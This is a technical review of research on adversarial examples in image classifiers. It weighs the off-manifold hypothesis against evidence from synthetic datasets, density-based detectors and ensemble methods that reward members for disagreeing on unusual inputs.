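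Random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With the typeface and letter fixed, six numbers describe a FONTS image, which has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would have about 0.8% of its squared length along a six-dimensional manifold, and about 6% along EMNIST's manifold if it has the estimated 50 dimensions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but much weaker evidence that they favour off-manifold directions.

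Stutz and colleagues next looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing latent variables instead of pixels. A valid example had to keep its true label, which they ensured on real images by training a separate generative model for each class. They found such examples on every dataset, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were usually meaningful to a person. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST, a clothing dataset. Most of the examples made from photographs of faces were not very realistic, because the generative models fitted the data badly. The FONTS examples avoid this problem because that dataset's manifold is exact, and they are enough to refute the strong version of the off-manifold hypothesis.

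Their most informative experiment varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. On-manifold adversarial examples thus behave like generalisation errors, the mistakes any model makes on natural inputs it has not seen. Ordinary adversarial examples are a different kind of failure, at least on these simple datasets. Training an ensemble to agree on natural inputs gives no particular reason to expect its members to disagree about on-manifold examples.

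The separate generative models rely on the assumption, which Kindermans and Staats criticise, that the classes lie on separate manifolds. A handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can look identical, so the classes sometimes meet. Without the true boundary between them, it is impossible to tell whether an on-manifold mistake is a blatant error or a reasonable answer to an ambiguous image.

### Squiggles, where every point has a known label

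Kindermans and Staats built the Squiggles datasets to get around this problem. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the curve from latent variables (1,200 in the main version), marks 100 points along it and checks for crossings. The program can therefore label any point on the manifold, including one that an attack has reached. The size of the smallest change to the latent variables that alters the true label also measures how hard the image is to classify.

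They trained a standard image network on 66 million of these images, without repeats, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly hard cases, with about 53% lying within a very small latent distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. They tried an attack on the latent variables at nine sizes, and the most damaging size reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger attacks sometimes did less damage because they made the curve easier to classify. An attack on the pixels with an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86% and worked on both easy and hard images. The sizes of latent and pixel attacks are measured in different units, but the latent attack did far less damage than the pixel attack at every size tested.

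If pixel attacks work by moving images off the manifold, widening the manifold until it contains the attacked images should stop them. Kindermans and Staats tried this by retraining the network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 on every pixel. The images have 60 by 60 pixels, so this noise typically has a length of 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the attack. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining mistakes were again mostly on hard images.

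This strongly supports the weak version of the hypothesis on this dataset, but noise training also makes a network's output change more gradually in every direction, which would help against small perturbations whether or not they leave the manifold. The retrained network also remained much more vulnerable to deliberate perturbations than to random noise of the same length, although the two are equally likely under the widened distribution. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the remaining failures.

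Raising the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels tested the role of codimension, because the curves still have 1,200 latent variables while the space around them grows from 3,600 dimensions to 14,400. Accuracy under the best on-manifold attack rose to 98.62%, while the network became more vulnerable to off-manifold pixel attacks, as the account based on codimension predicts. Noise training still helped, but accuracy was 88.52%, a little lower than at the smaller size, under an attack scaled up to give the same change per pixel.

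Noise training had helped much less with photographs in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet collection. Kindermans and Staats expect that even a bigger and cleaner version of ImageNet would leave networks open to adversarial examples. Their Squiggles training set was already about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and its labels were perfect.

### Errors on the manifold itself

*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, gives the best-known counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. Its two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so a point is on the manifold exactly when its distance from the centre is 1 or 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues searched for the network's mistakes only among points on the same sphere as the starting point, so every mistake they found was on the manifold and had the same true label as the starting point. The average distance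 to a mistake was 0.18, which is small for this dataset, where the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that any model with a small but fixed error rate must have mistakes close to most points. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, $p$ its accuracy there (at least one half), $n$ the number of dimensions, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake. Then

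$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The theorem makes no other assumption about the model. To keep its mistakes as far away as possible from typical points, a model would have to gather them all into one cap around a pole. But in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and comes near to most points.

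The bound rises slowly as accuracy improves. With the constant set to 1, as Gilmer and colleagues do in their plots, a model that errs on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions has an average distance to the nearest error of at most 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.21. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distances were close to the largest the theorem allows.

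However, each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, whereas photographs are thought to lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On a sphere whose surface has only 20 dimensions, the same formula gives a distance of about 0.51 for an error rate of 1%. That is half the radius, which is not a small perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues found no mistakes when they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, although their search could have missed some. The spheres show that close on-manifold errors are possible, and that they are to be expected when the manifold itself has many dimensions. They do not show whether photographs have such errors at similarly small distances.

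Their calculation for MNIST suggests that mistakes on real data have a different cause. They constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore doesn't explain why mistakes lie so close to the digits, and off-manifold directions could be an explanation.

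*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect classifier on the spheres, even under attack, so they do not force every learning method to fail, either. Copying the label of the nearest training point doesn't work, because a random point on the outer sphere is closer to a random point on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to another on the outer sphere (about 1.84 away).

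*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) discusses similar theorems for more general data. They apply when the data fill some volume. Data on a thin manifold don't, but adding a little random noise to each pixel gives them volume, and the theorems then apply to the noisy images. A classifier that can output "don't know" may avoid the theorems' conclusion, because it can give labels in only a very small part of the space, where adversarial examples need not exist. In theory this is encouraging for a defence based on rejection, provided that the model can identify which inputs to reject.

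### Density models and the defences built on them

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested a statistical form of the hypothesis on CIFAR-10, which is that adversarial inputs have low probability under the distribution of the training data. They used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

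To judge a new image, the detector counts how many of the $N$ training images have a density no higher than the new image's. If that count is $T$, the p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. An image less likely than all 50,000 training images gets a p-value of about 0.00002, and the detector flags it.

Four kinds of attack, each allowed to change every pixel by up to 8 of its 256 levels, all lowered the density. Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the density, but it only reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87%, while the most damaging attacks reduced accuracy to zero. An input can therefore be off-manifold without fooling a model, so the hypothesis needs a further explanation of why some off-manifold directions are so much worse than others.

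PixelDefend, Song and colleagues' defence based on these measurements, moves each pixel slightly towards its most likely value under PixelCNN, then passes the image to an ordinary classifier. Against their strongest attack, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%. The best combination of PixelDefend and adversarial training reached 70%, compared with 32% for the best network with adversarial training alone. They thought an attack on the whole system would be hard to find, because their own attempts had run into vanishing gradients and they expected that perturbations that fool a classifier would rarely also produce images with high probability under a separately trained density model.

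Adaptive attacks defeated both the detector and the defence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) set a density threshold that rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of adversarial images from an attack that did not account for the detector. A second attack optimised images for both a wrong label and a high density, and the detector caught none of them. The density model assigned these images higher likelihoods than the natural images they came from. An attack on the whole of PixelDefend cut its accuracy from 75% to 10%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% with a different attack, and found that adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

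A learned denoiser that had won a public competition for defences did no better. It is an autoencoder trained to remove perturbations before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0% when attackers treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network.

The adaptive attacks may have found images that are on the manifold, which would count against the hypothesis. Or PixelCNN may give a high density to images that are not natural, in which case the attacks only exposed a fault in its approximation of the manifold. Kindermans and Staats take the second view, and blame the difficulty of learning a good manifold. Song and colleagues had already noticed that PixelCNN was good at detecting perturbations that lowered an image's density but not ones that raised it. The second explanation therefore seems more likely, but nobody can confirm it without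 knowing the true manifold. The answer makes little difference to someone defending a system, because an attacker only has to get past the detector in use.

### How much of the input space each class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the geometry from the network's side. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network puts in that class with high confidence. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to class $c$ for input $x$, and $D$ is the number of input dimensions, this is

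$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Most of these inputs may look nothing like the class. Each sample from the set starts as an image of random noise, which is changed step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class until it passes 0.9. The dimension of a large collection of these samples is then estimated in two ways.

The participation ratio is based on how the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

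$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $D$ if the variance is the same in every direction. The other measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. Half of the ratios should exceed 2 on a line, compared with about 1.035 on a 20-dimensional surface. With limited samples this method underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

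For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. The gap in participation ratios was even larger, and it appeared in every kind of network they tried:

| Network and images | Input dimensions | Natural images of a class | Network's perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
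| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

CLIP learns to match images with captions, and its perceptual manifold for a given caption is the set of images that match the caption closely. The manifold for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

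Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that fills nearly all of the input space must come close to every point in it, so every image has an input nearby that the network confidently calls a cat. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the unit cube. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is roughly

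$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance perpendicular to the ellipsoid. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 509 when $d$ is 20, but only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains along the ellipsoid's own directions. In a simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

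This account predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and that random points lie further from those manifolds. Both patterns appeared across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robust accuracy, and again on ImageNet. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce this dimension. In one of the more robust networks, with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and some of the samples for these classes were recognisable as animals. In most other cases the samples still looked like noise.

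The headline dimensions need careful interpretation because the sampling starts from noise. A million images of pure uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528 dimensions, nearly the same as the results for ordinary networks. The procedure barely has to change the noise before such a network becomes confident, so the samples keep the spread of the original noise. The results do show that confident regions lie close to almost any noise image, but they don't measure the shape of those regions. If a network's confidence score is continuous, the set of inputs scoring above a threshold has the full dimension of the input space unless it is empty, whether the network is robust or fragile.

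It also means that the two predictions are not fully independent. If the procedure has to move noise images a long way towards a class, they are likely to lose more of their original spread, which lowers the estimated dimension. And the link between dimension and robustness is loose in places. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the network with no robustness at all. The simplified model leaves a gap too. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the usual L-infinity budget of 8 levels per pixel has an L2 length of at most 1.74. Being much closer than another random point is not the same as being within an attacker's reach. (For real networks, the measured squared distances did fall towards zero.)

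### Whether this supports the off-manifold hypothesis or replaces it

Salvatore and colleagues think their account implies that off-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they don't think the off-manifold hypothesis can be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues seem to support some of the hypothesis's premises but propose a different cause.

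This supports the premise that training barely constrains a model away from natural data. A network that confidently classifies slightly altered noise as a cat clearly has no reliable outputs there. The account also fits the weak version of the hypothesis. If natural images vary in about 20 dimensions and a wrong class's region lies close by in nearly all 3,072, the shortest path to that region will usually be almost entirely off-manifold. But random noise would be almost entirely off-manifold too. Attacks would then succeed because of the size of the class regions, and leaving the manifold would be a side effect. The account also gives no reason to think that a step along the manifold is safe.

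The difference matters for ensembles. If attacks worked only because inputs off the manifold are unfamiliar, members trained differently might give different answers on them. But if every member's "cat" region fills most of the space, those regions may overlap heavily. As a rough illustration, if each region were a flat surface of 3,060 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, ten such surfaces in general position would still share 2,952 dimensions. All ten members would confidently agree on any input in that shared part. Real regions are not flat, and the overlap might be too far from a given image to help an attacker. Still, this account gives no reason to expect members to disagree merely because an input is unnatural.

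Two other recent papers approach the separation from the attacker's side. *NatADiff* (2025) describes how to make a diffusion model generate images that a classifier gets wrong, by guiding it towards the region where two classes meet. In two-dimensional plots, the generated images form clusters between the true class and the target class. This agrees with the Squiggles finding that on-manifold errors tend to lie near the true boundary. But the plots use a classifier's internal features rather than distances between images, so they are weak evidence of whether the generated images are on the natural-data manifold. Some of the images may also be ambiguous to a person.

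*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) claims that the off-manifold part of a perturbation exploits peculiarities of the model it was made for and often fails on other models, and that attacks kept closer to the manifold transfer better. If so, members of an ensemble should disagree about ordinary attacks made for one of them, but an attacker could avoid this by removing the off-manifold part. The evidence about the manifold is indirect, because the method often approximates it with simple operations such as resizing an image, which removes fine detail that is not necessarily off-manifold. The same result would also fit the account based on non-robust features.

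### The premises that survive

The premise that natural inputs lie near a low-dimensional manifold holds up reasonably well if it is read as a claim about where most of the variation is. A CIFAR-10 class has a participation ratio of about 10, while 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in the whole dataset. The participation ratio is much lower partly because it gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance.

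The premise about training is only partly correct. Outputs far from natural data are poorly constrained, but models also make mistakes on the manifold, inside the safety space. More training data reduces these mistakes on simple datasets, but no detector of unnatural inputs would find the remaining ones, because their inputs lie on the manifold.

The strong version of the hypothesis is false, but the weak version is well supported on synthetic data and simple images, where the smallest successful perturbations are mostly off-manifold. The weak version is also plausible for photographs, though the evidence there depends on imperfect stand-ins for the manifold. It describes attacks that were not designed to stay near the manifold. The density detector failed as soon as an attacker took it into account, so a defender can't rely on future attacks having the same geometry.

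The defence also assumes that differently trained models can behave differently on adversarial inputs while agreeing on natural ones. Most of these experiments used one model at a time, so they do not test this assumption. Even if adversarial inputs are off-manifold, the members of an ensemble will disagree about them only if something in their training makes them do so.

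## Training members to agree on natural inputs and disagree elsewhere

Ordinary training does little to constrain how a model behaves away from natural inputs, but two models may still behave the same way there. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained pairs of small networks on two-dimensional datasets with wide gaps, so many different boundaries could have separated the classes. Networks that differed only in their random initialisation learned essentially the same boundary.

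An older technique, negative correlation learning, rewards members for differing on the training data. In the same tests, it had no effect at low strength, and at a strength of 2 or more it reduced one of the two networks to random guessing. Ross and colleagues had to search for settings in between, and these moved the decision boundaries among the training points but not in the gaps in the data. Each training input has one correct label, so members can predict different labels for it only if some of them are wrong. A defender who wants disagreement must therefore choose other inputs on which to reward it.

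### Rewarding disagreement under random noise

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, used training images with random noise added. Let $\sigma_n(x)$ be the list of class probabilities that member $n$ of $N$ gives to input $x$, and $\sigma_n^y(x)$ its probability for the correct label $y$. The loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sigma_n^y(x) \;+\; \lambda \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{n<m} \sigma_n(\tilde{x}) \cdot \sigma_m(\tilde{x}).$$

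The first term is the members' average cross-entropy on the clean image, which falls as they assign more probability to the correct label. The second term measures their agreement on $\tilde{x}$, a copy of the image with independent noise, drawn uniformly between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, added to each pixel. It is the dot product of two members' class probabilities, averaged over all pairs. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and disagreement on noisy ones.

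Suppose there are three classes and two members, whose outputs on a noisy image are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Their agreement is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59. If the second member changes its output to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the agreement drops to 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.17. If both members instead spread their probability evenly over the three classes, the agreement is 0.33, so uncertainty is worse than confident disagreement under this loss.

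Agreement reaches its minimum of zero only when no two members give any probability to the same class. This is possible when there are at least as many classes as members, because each member can then put all its probability on a different class. With two classes and five members, the lowest possible average is 0.4, reached when the members split three against two and four of the ten pairs agree completely. That is only slightly below the 0.5 they would score by all giving 50% to each class. The method is therefore poorly suited to two-class tasks such as spam filtering.

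The problem with ten classes is different, because members can get most of the reward just by becoming unsure together. If five members all spread their probability evenly, they score 0.1, which is 90% of the way from complete agreement to zero. Confident disagreement still gives the lowest score.

The noise is also meant to be harmless, so the noisy image keeps its true label, and a network that handles noise well will still classify it correctly. The second term then penalises members for agreeing on the correct answer, which Bagnall and colleagues admit may seem counterintuitive. They want the members to react differently to any perturbation, and hope this makes the members' decision boundaries diverse. In effect, they are trying to shrink the safety space until it excludes even faint noise.

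### The rank vote

To decide whether to reject an input, the ensemble has each member rank all the labels from most to least likely, starting at 0. It adds up the ranks for each label and uses the smallest total as its measure of disagreement. If this total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the ensemble rejects the input. Otherwise it adds up the members' probabilities for each label and outputs the label with the highest sum.

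If three of five members rank "cat" first and the other two rank it second, its total is 2. If those two rank it fourth instead, the total is 6. Bagnall and colleagues used a threshold of 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, so on either dataset the ensemble would accept the input in the first case and reject it in the second, unless another label had a low enough total. An attacker can therefore succeed by getting three members to rank the wrong label first and the other two to rank it second.

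### Results on CIFAR-10

Each ensemble had five members. The MNIST members had a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the CIFAR-10 members were standard convolutional networks. The noise limit $\eta$ was 0.18 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 (about 8 of 256 brightness levels). Bagnall and colleagues chose these limits partly by how well they helped detect a white-box fast gradient sign attack on validation images, which biases the results for that attack in the defence's favour.

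They also used the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments, and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, moves the input towards the nearest boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The last column below gives the share of all inputs that the ensemble accepted and mislabelled, calculated from the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted inputs.

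| Input to the CIFAR-10 ensemble | Mean L2 change | Labelled correctly | Rejected | Accepted and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 81.6% | 4.6% | 15% |
| Harmless random noise | 0.6 | 76.9% | 39.2% | 10% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 1.7 | 10.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative, white-box | 1.0 | 8.0% | 48.8% | 50% |
| DeepFool, white-box | 0.03 | 37.5% | 42.6% | 35% |
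| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 2.3 | 7.2% | 68.1% | 30% |
| Carlini-Wagner, oblivious | 1.3 | 48.4% | 6.4% | 47% |
| Basic iterative, also seeking agreement | 1.0 | 26.4% | 27.1% | 49% |

The ensemble stopped nearly every fast gradient sign attack, but its detection rate fell by half when the attack took many small steps instead of one. It also rejected 39.2% of images with noise of at most 5 brightness levels per pixel, even though such noise barely affects an ordinary classifier. Any camera that adds a little noise could therefore cause false alarms.

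Distance may explain the DeepFool result. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 on each of 3,072 pixel values almost always has an L2 length close to 0.96, so training rewarded disagreement at about that distance from an image. DeepFool's perturbations were about a thirtieth as long. The loss did not require the members to disagree so close to an image, where they had also learned to agree. Bagnall and colleagues report that the same attack left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 12.02% accuracy, so the ensemble did help. They don't report the length of the perturbations for that classifier, so it is unclear whether the disagreement training moved the ensemble's boundary closer to the images.

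The oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 30% for the white-box attack, and used smaller perturbations. An attacker with full access could have run the oblivious attack, so this reversal is a symptom of gradient masking, and the 68.1% detection rate is not a reliable measure of the defence.

In another run with a more aggressive setting, an oblivious attack reduced accuracy to 9.6%, and the ensemble rejected only 7.0% of the inputs, so it must have accepted and mislabelled at least 83%. The mean L2 change was 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high.

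### When the attack also seeks agreement

Bagnall and colleagues tested their defence against adaptive attacks, which many papers on defences in that period did not do. They changed the fast gradient sign and basic iterative attacks to maximise both terms of the training loss at once, so that members would be wrong but agree with each other. With a weight of 0.27 on agreement, the white-box basic iterative attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 26.4% and detection to 27.1%.

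This is a serious failure of the detector, but the attack gained nothing overall. It got a mislabelled image accepted 49% of the time, about the same as the 50% when it ignored the detector. It evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often, possibly because the agreement term also rewards agreement on the correct label. When the weight was 1, the ensemble rejected only 7.9% of attacked images but correctly labelled 57.0% of all attacked images.

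An attack that pushed every member towards one chosen wrong label would avoid that conflict. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack comes close because it raises the members' total score for a wrong label, and Bagnall and colleagues expected high agreement as a by-product. But two or three extremely confident members can make the total high while the rest still rank the label low enough to trigger a rejection. None of these tests aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at the rank vote.

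The combined attack did much worse on MNIST. With an agreement weight of 0.25, the ensemble rejected 99.5% of the inputs from the basic iterative version, and with a weight of 1 it correctly labelled 91.3% of those it accepted. The ensemble rejected only 0.9% of clean digits, but 30.4% of digits with harmless noise.

Most importantly, Bagnall and colleagues give no results for five separately trained networks with the same rank vote, so it is unclear how much of the detection comes from the disagreement term and how much from having five networks. They also leave out the value of $\lambda$ they used in training, and report one threshold for each dataset instead of the full trade-off between detection and false alarms. They tested the combined attacks with only a few agreement weights. With these gaps, their paper is decent evidence that the loss produces an ensemble sensitive to perturbations,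 but weak evidence that an informed attacker would have much trouble defeating the ensemble.

### Choosing other inputs to disagree on

Noisy copies of training images lie close to the natural-data manifold. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, went to the other extreme and rewarded disagreement over the whole input space. Their ensembles predict numbers instead of classes. If $\mu_m(x)$ is the prediction of member $m$, training minimises

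$$L_{\text{in}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\operatorname{Var}_m \mu_m(x)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the usual loss on the training data, $Q$ is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, and $\gamma$ is the largest weight that doesn't harm predictions on held-out data.

They wanted to prevent what they call uncertainty collapse, in which a handful of networks can agree by chance far from any training data, making the ensemble look confident without justification. They justify the uniform distribution with a theorem that it has the smallest worst-case divergence from whatever distribution future inputs follow. Any other choice gives some inputs less probability than the uniform distribution does, and future inputs might be concentrated among them.

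That is a sensible precaution if one knows nothing about future inputs, but an attacker's inputs lie close to natural ones, and a uniform sample almost never does. A CIFAR-10-sized image of uniform static is typically at an L2 distance of 16 or more from every photograph, while the usual attack limit allows at most 1.74. Members could therefore disagree about all the static and still agree about every attacked photograph. Jain and colleagues did not set out to detect attacks. They report better predictions and better-calibrated uncertainty on unfamiliar data, including protein-binding measurements and photographs of faces.

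One of their variants comes closer to what a defence needs. It moves each random input one step in the direction that makes the members' predictions more alike, then rewards the members for disagreeing there. The training thus searches for inputs on which the members agree without good reason, as an adaptive attacker would, but it starts from random inputs rather than natural ones.

Another option is to use real data from a different source. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start from the observation that networks tend to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the label. If one model recognises a bird by its texture, a second model that has to disagree with it about unfamiliar pictures can't use the same texture, and might learn the bird's shape. For two classes, their penalty on an unfamiliar input $\tilde{x}$ is

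$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that model 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The quantity in brackets equals one minus the dot product that Bagnall and colleagues use. The two penalties therefore favour the same outputs, but with the logarithm, complete agreement has an infinite cost. Pagliardini and colleagues found it unstable to train both models at once, so they train the first in the ordinary way and then fit the second to differ from it.

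Their reasoning matters for attacks because, on the non-robust-features account, attacks exploit patterns that all members learn. If disagreement training made members use different patterns, changing one pattern might fool only one of them. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, Pagliardini and colleagues used adversarial perturbations as the unfamiliar inputs, and the second model learned a more complex boundary. They did not test this on images against an attacker.

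Suitable unfamiliar data can be hard to find. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of the same method that doesn't need a separate dataset, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) generates the unfamiliar inputs with a diffusion model. The 2023 paper also reports that ensembles whose members disagreed more had lower average accuracy. Rewarding disagreement only outside the natural inputs may reduce the conflict between accuracy and diversity, but it doesn't remove it.

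*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) instead gives each member a different label for the same unlabelled inputs. It also finds that scoring inputs by disagreement can worsen detection in a standard ensemble because the members are too alike for the score to work.

### Blurred images and a different measure of disagreement

The newest of these methods, from *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026), also generates its own unfamiliar inputs. It works with satellite images and spiking neural networks, which pass on discrete pulses instead of continuous values. To save computation, the ensemble members are small classifiers that share one frozen network for extracting features. With ordinary training, these classifiers can end up making nearly the same predictions.

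Anumasa and colleagues blur about 30% of the images in each training batch and reward disagreement on those, while every member learns the correct labels of the rest. They chose blur after measuring how five separately trained networks responded to various changes to the images. Mutual information, the measure of disagreement that Malinin and Gales describe, rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.288 on heavily blurred ones. Noise also made the networks uncertain, but they rejected it because it severely distorts the statistics of natural images, whereas a blurred scene keeps its main colours and layout.

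They maximise a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the same quantity as the mutual information. This avoids the dot product's weakness with many classes, because members that all become equally unsure get no reward. Members can score well only by predicting different things. In their tests on two other collections of aerial images, three shared networks, each with five classifiers, matched or beat five complete networks at detecting unfamiliar images, with about 38% fewer parameters.

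There are two reasons to doubt that this would carry over to attacks. Blurring removes fine detail, while most attacks add it, so training the members to disagree on blurred images doesn't specifically train them to disagree on attacked ones. The bigger problem is that all the members use features from the same frozen network. If an attack makes that network produce the features of a typical airport for a picture of a forest, every member will label the picture an airport, because they were all trained to agree on images with those features.

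### Members that become unsure when attacked

It would seem more direct to use attacked images themselves as training inputs. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, do this, but reward uncertainty where Bagnall and colleagues reward conflict. For two members $f^1$ and $f^2$, let $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ be versions of an image $x$ attacked to fool each of them. The loss for the first member is

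$$C(f^1(x)) + C(f^1(x^{(1)})) + \lambda_{\text{pm}}\, q\, C(f^1(x^{(2)})) - \lambda_{\text{dm}} (1-q)\, H(f^1(x^{(2)})),$$

where $C$ is the cross-entropy with the true label, $H$ is entropy, and $q$ is the probability that $f^1$ gives to the true label of $x^{(2)}$.

The first two terms train the member on clean images and on attacks against itself, as in adversarial training. The others train it on images crafted to fool its partner. If the member labels such an image correctly, $q$ is high and the third term reinforces the correct answer. If the image fools the member too, $q$ is low and the last term pushes its output towards equal probabilities for all classes.

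This makes sense for an ensemble that averages its outputs. Suppose the partner has learned to give 60% to the correct label "dog" and 40% to "cat". If the first member gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the average favours "cat" by 65% to 35%. If the first member instead gives 10% to each of ten classes, the average favours "dog" by 35% to 25%. Confident disagreement can therefore help a detector but hurt an ensemble that has to give the correct answer.

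Bui and colleagues compared their ensembles with ensembles of the same size that were adversarially trained as one model. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by at most 8 levels, their ensemble of three residual networks (a common design for image classifiers) had a robust accuracy of 48.6% against projected gradient descent, compared with 43.8% for the baseline. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, the figures were 20.8% and 18.4%. With two networks, the lead was 3.0 points under projected gradient descent but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is too small to be meaningful on the 1,000 images they used. The advantage held up better with plainer convolutional networks, where their three-member ensemble scored 31.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.5% for the baseline.

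The two terms that coordinate the members account for only part of the ensemble's robustness. When Bui and colleagues switched both off in a two-member ensemble, robust accuracy fell from 45.5% to 43.3%. They also found that attacks transferred more easily between their members than between those of less robust ensembles, because their members were individually stronger. They conclude that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct attacks.

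*Learning from Peers* (2025) trains each member harder on attacked images that split the others, since its own vote will then decide the outcome. This training aims to resolve disagreement in favour of the correct label rather than preserve it as a warning.

For detection, Bui and colleagues turn off the third term and give the last one five times the weight. The members then make confident predictions on clean images and nearly uniform ones on attacked images, so the detector measures the entropy of the ensemble's prediction. Unlike the rank vote, this detector doesn't rely on disagreement, since members that all make nearly uniform predictions agree with each other.

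Entropy separated clean from attacked images well, even when attacks could change each pixel by only 1 of 255 levels. For those attacks, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.934, meaning that a random attacked image had higher entropy than a random clean one 93.4% of the time. Accuracy on clean images rose to 91.0% with two residual networks, from 84.5% in the version built for robustness.

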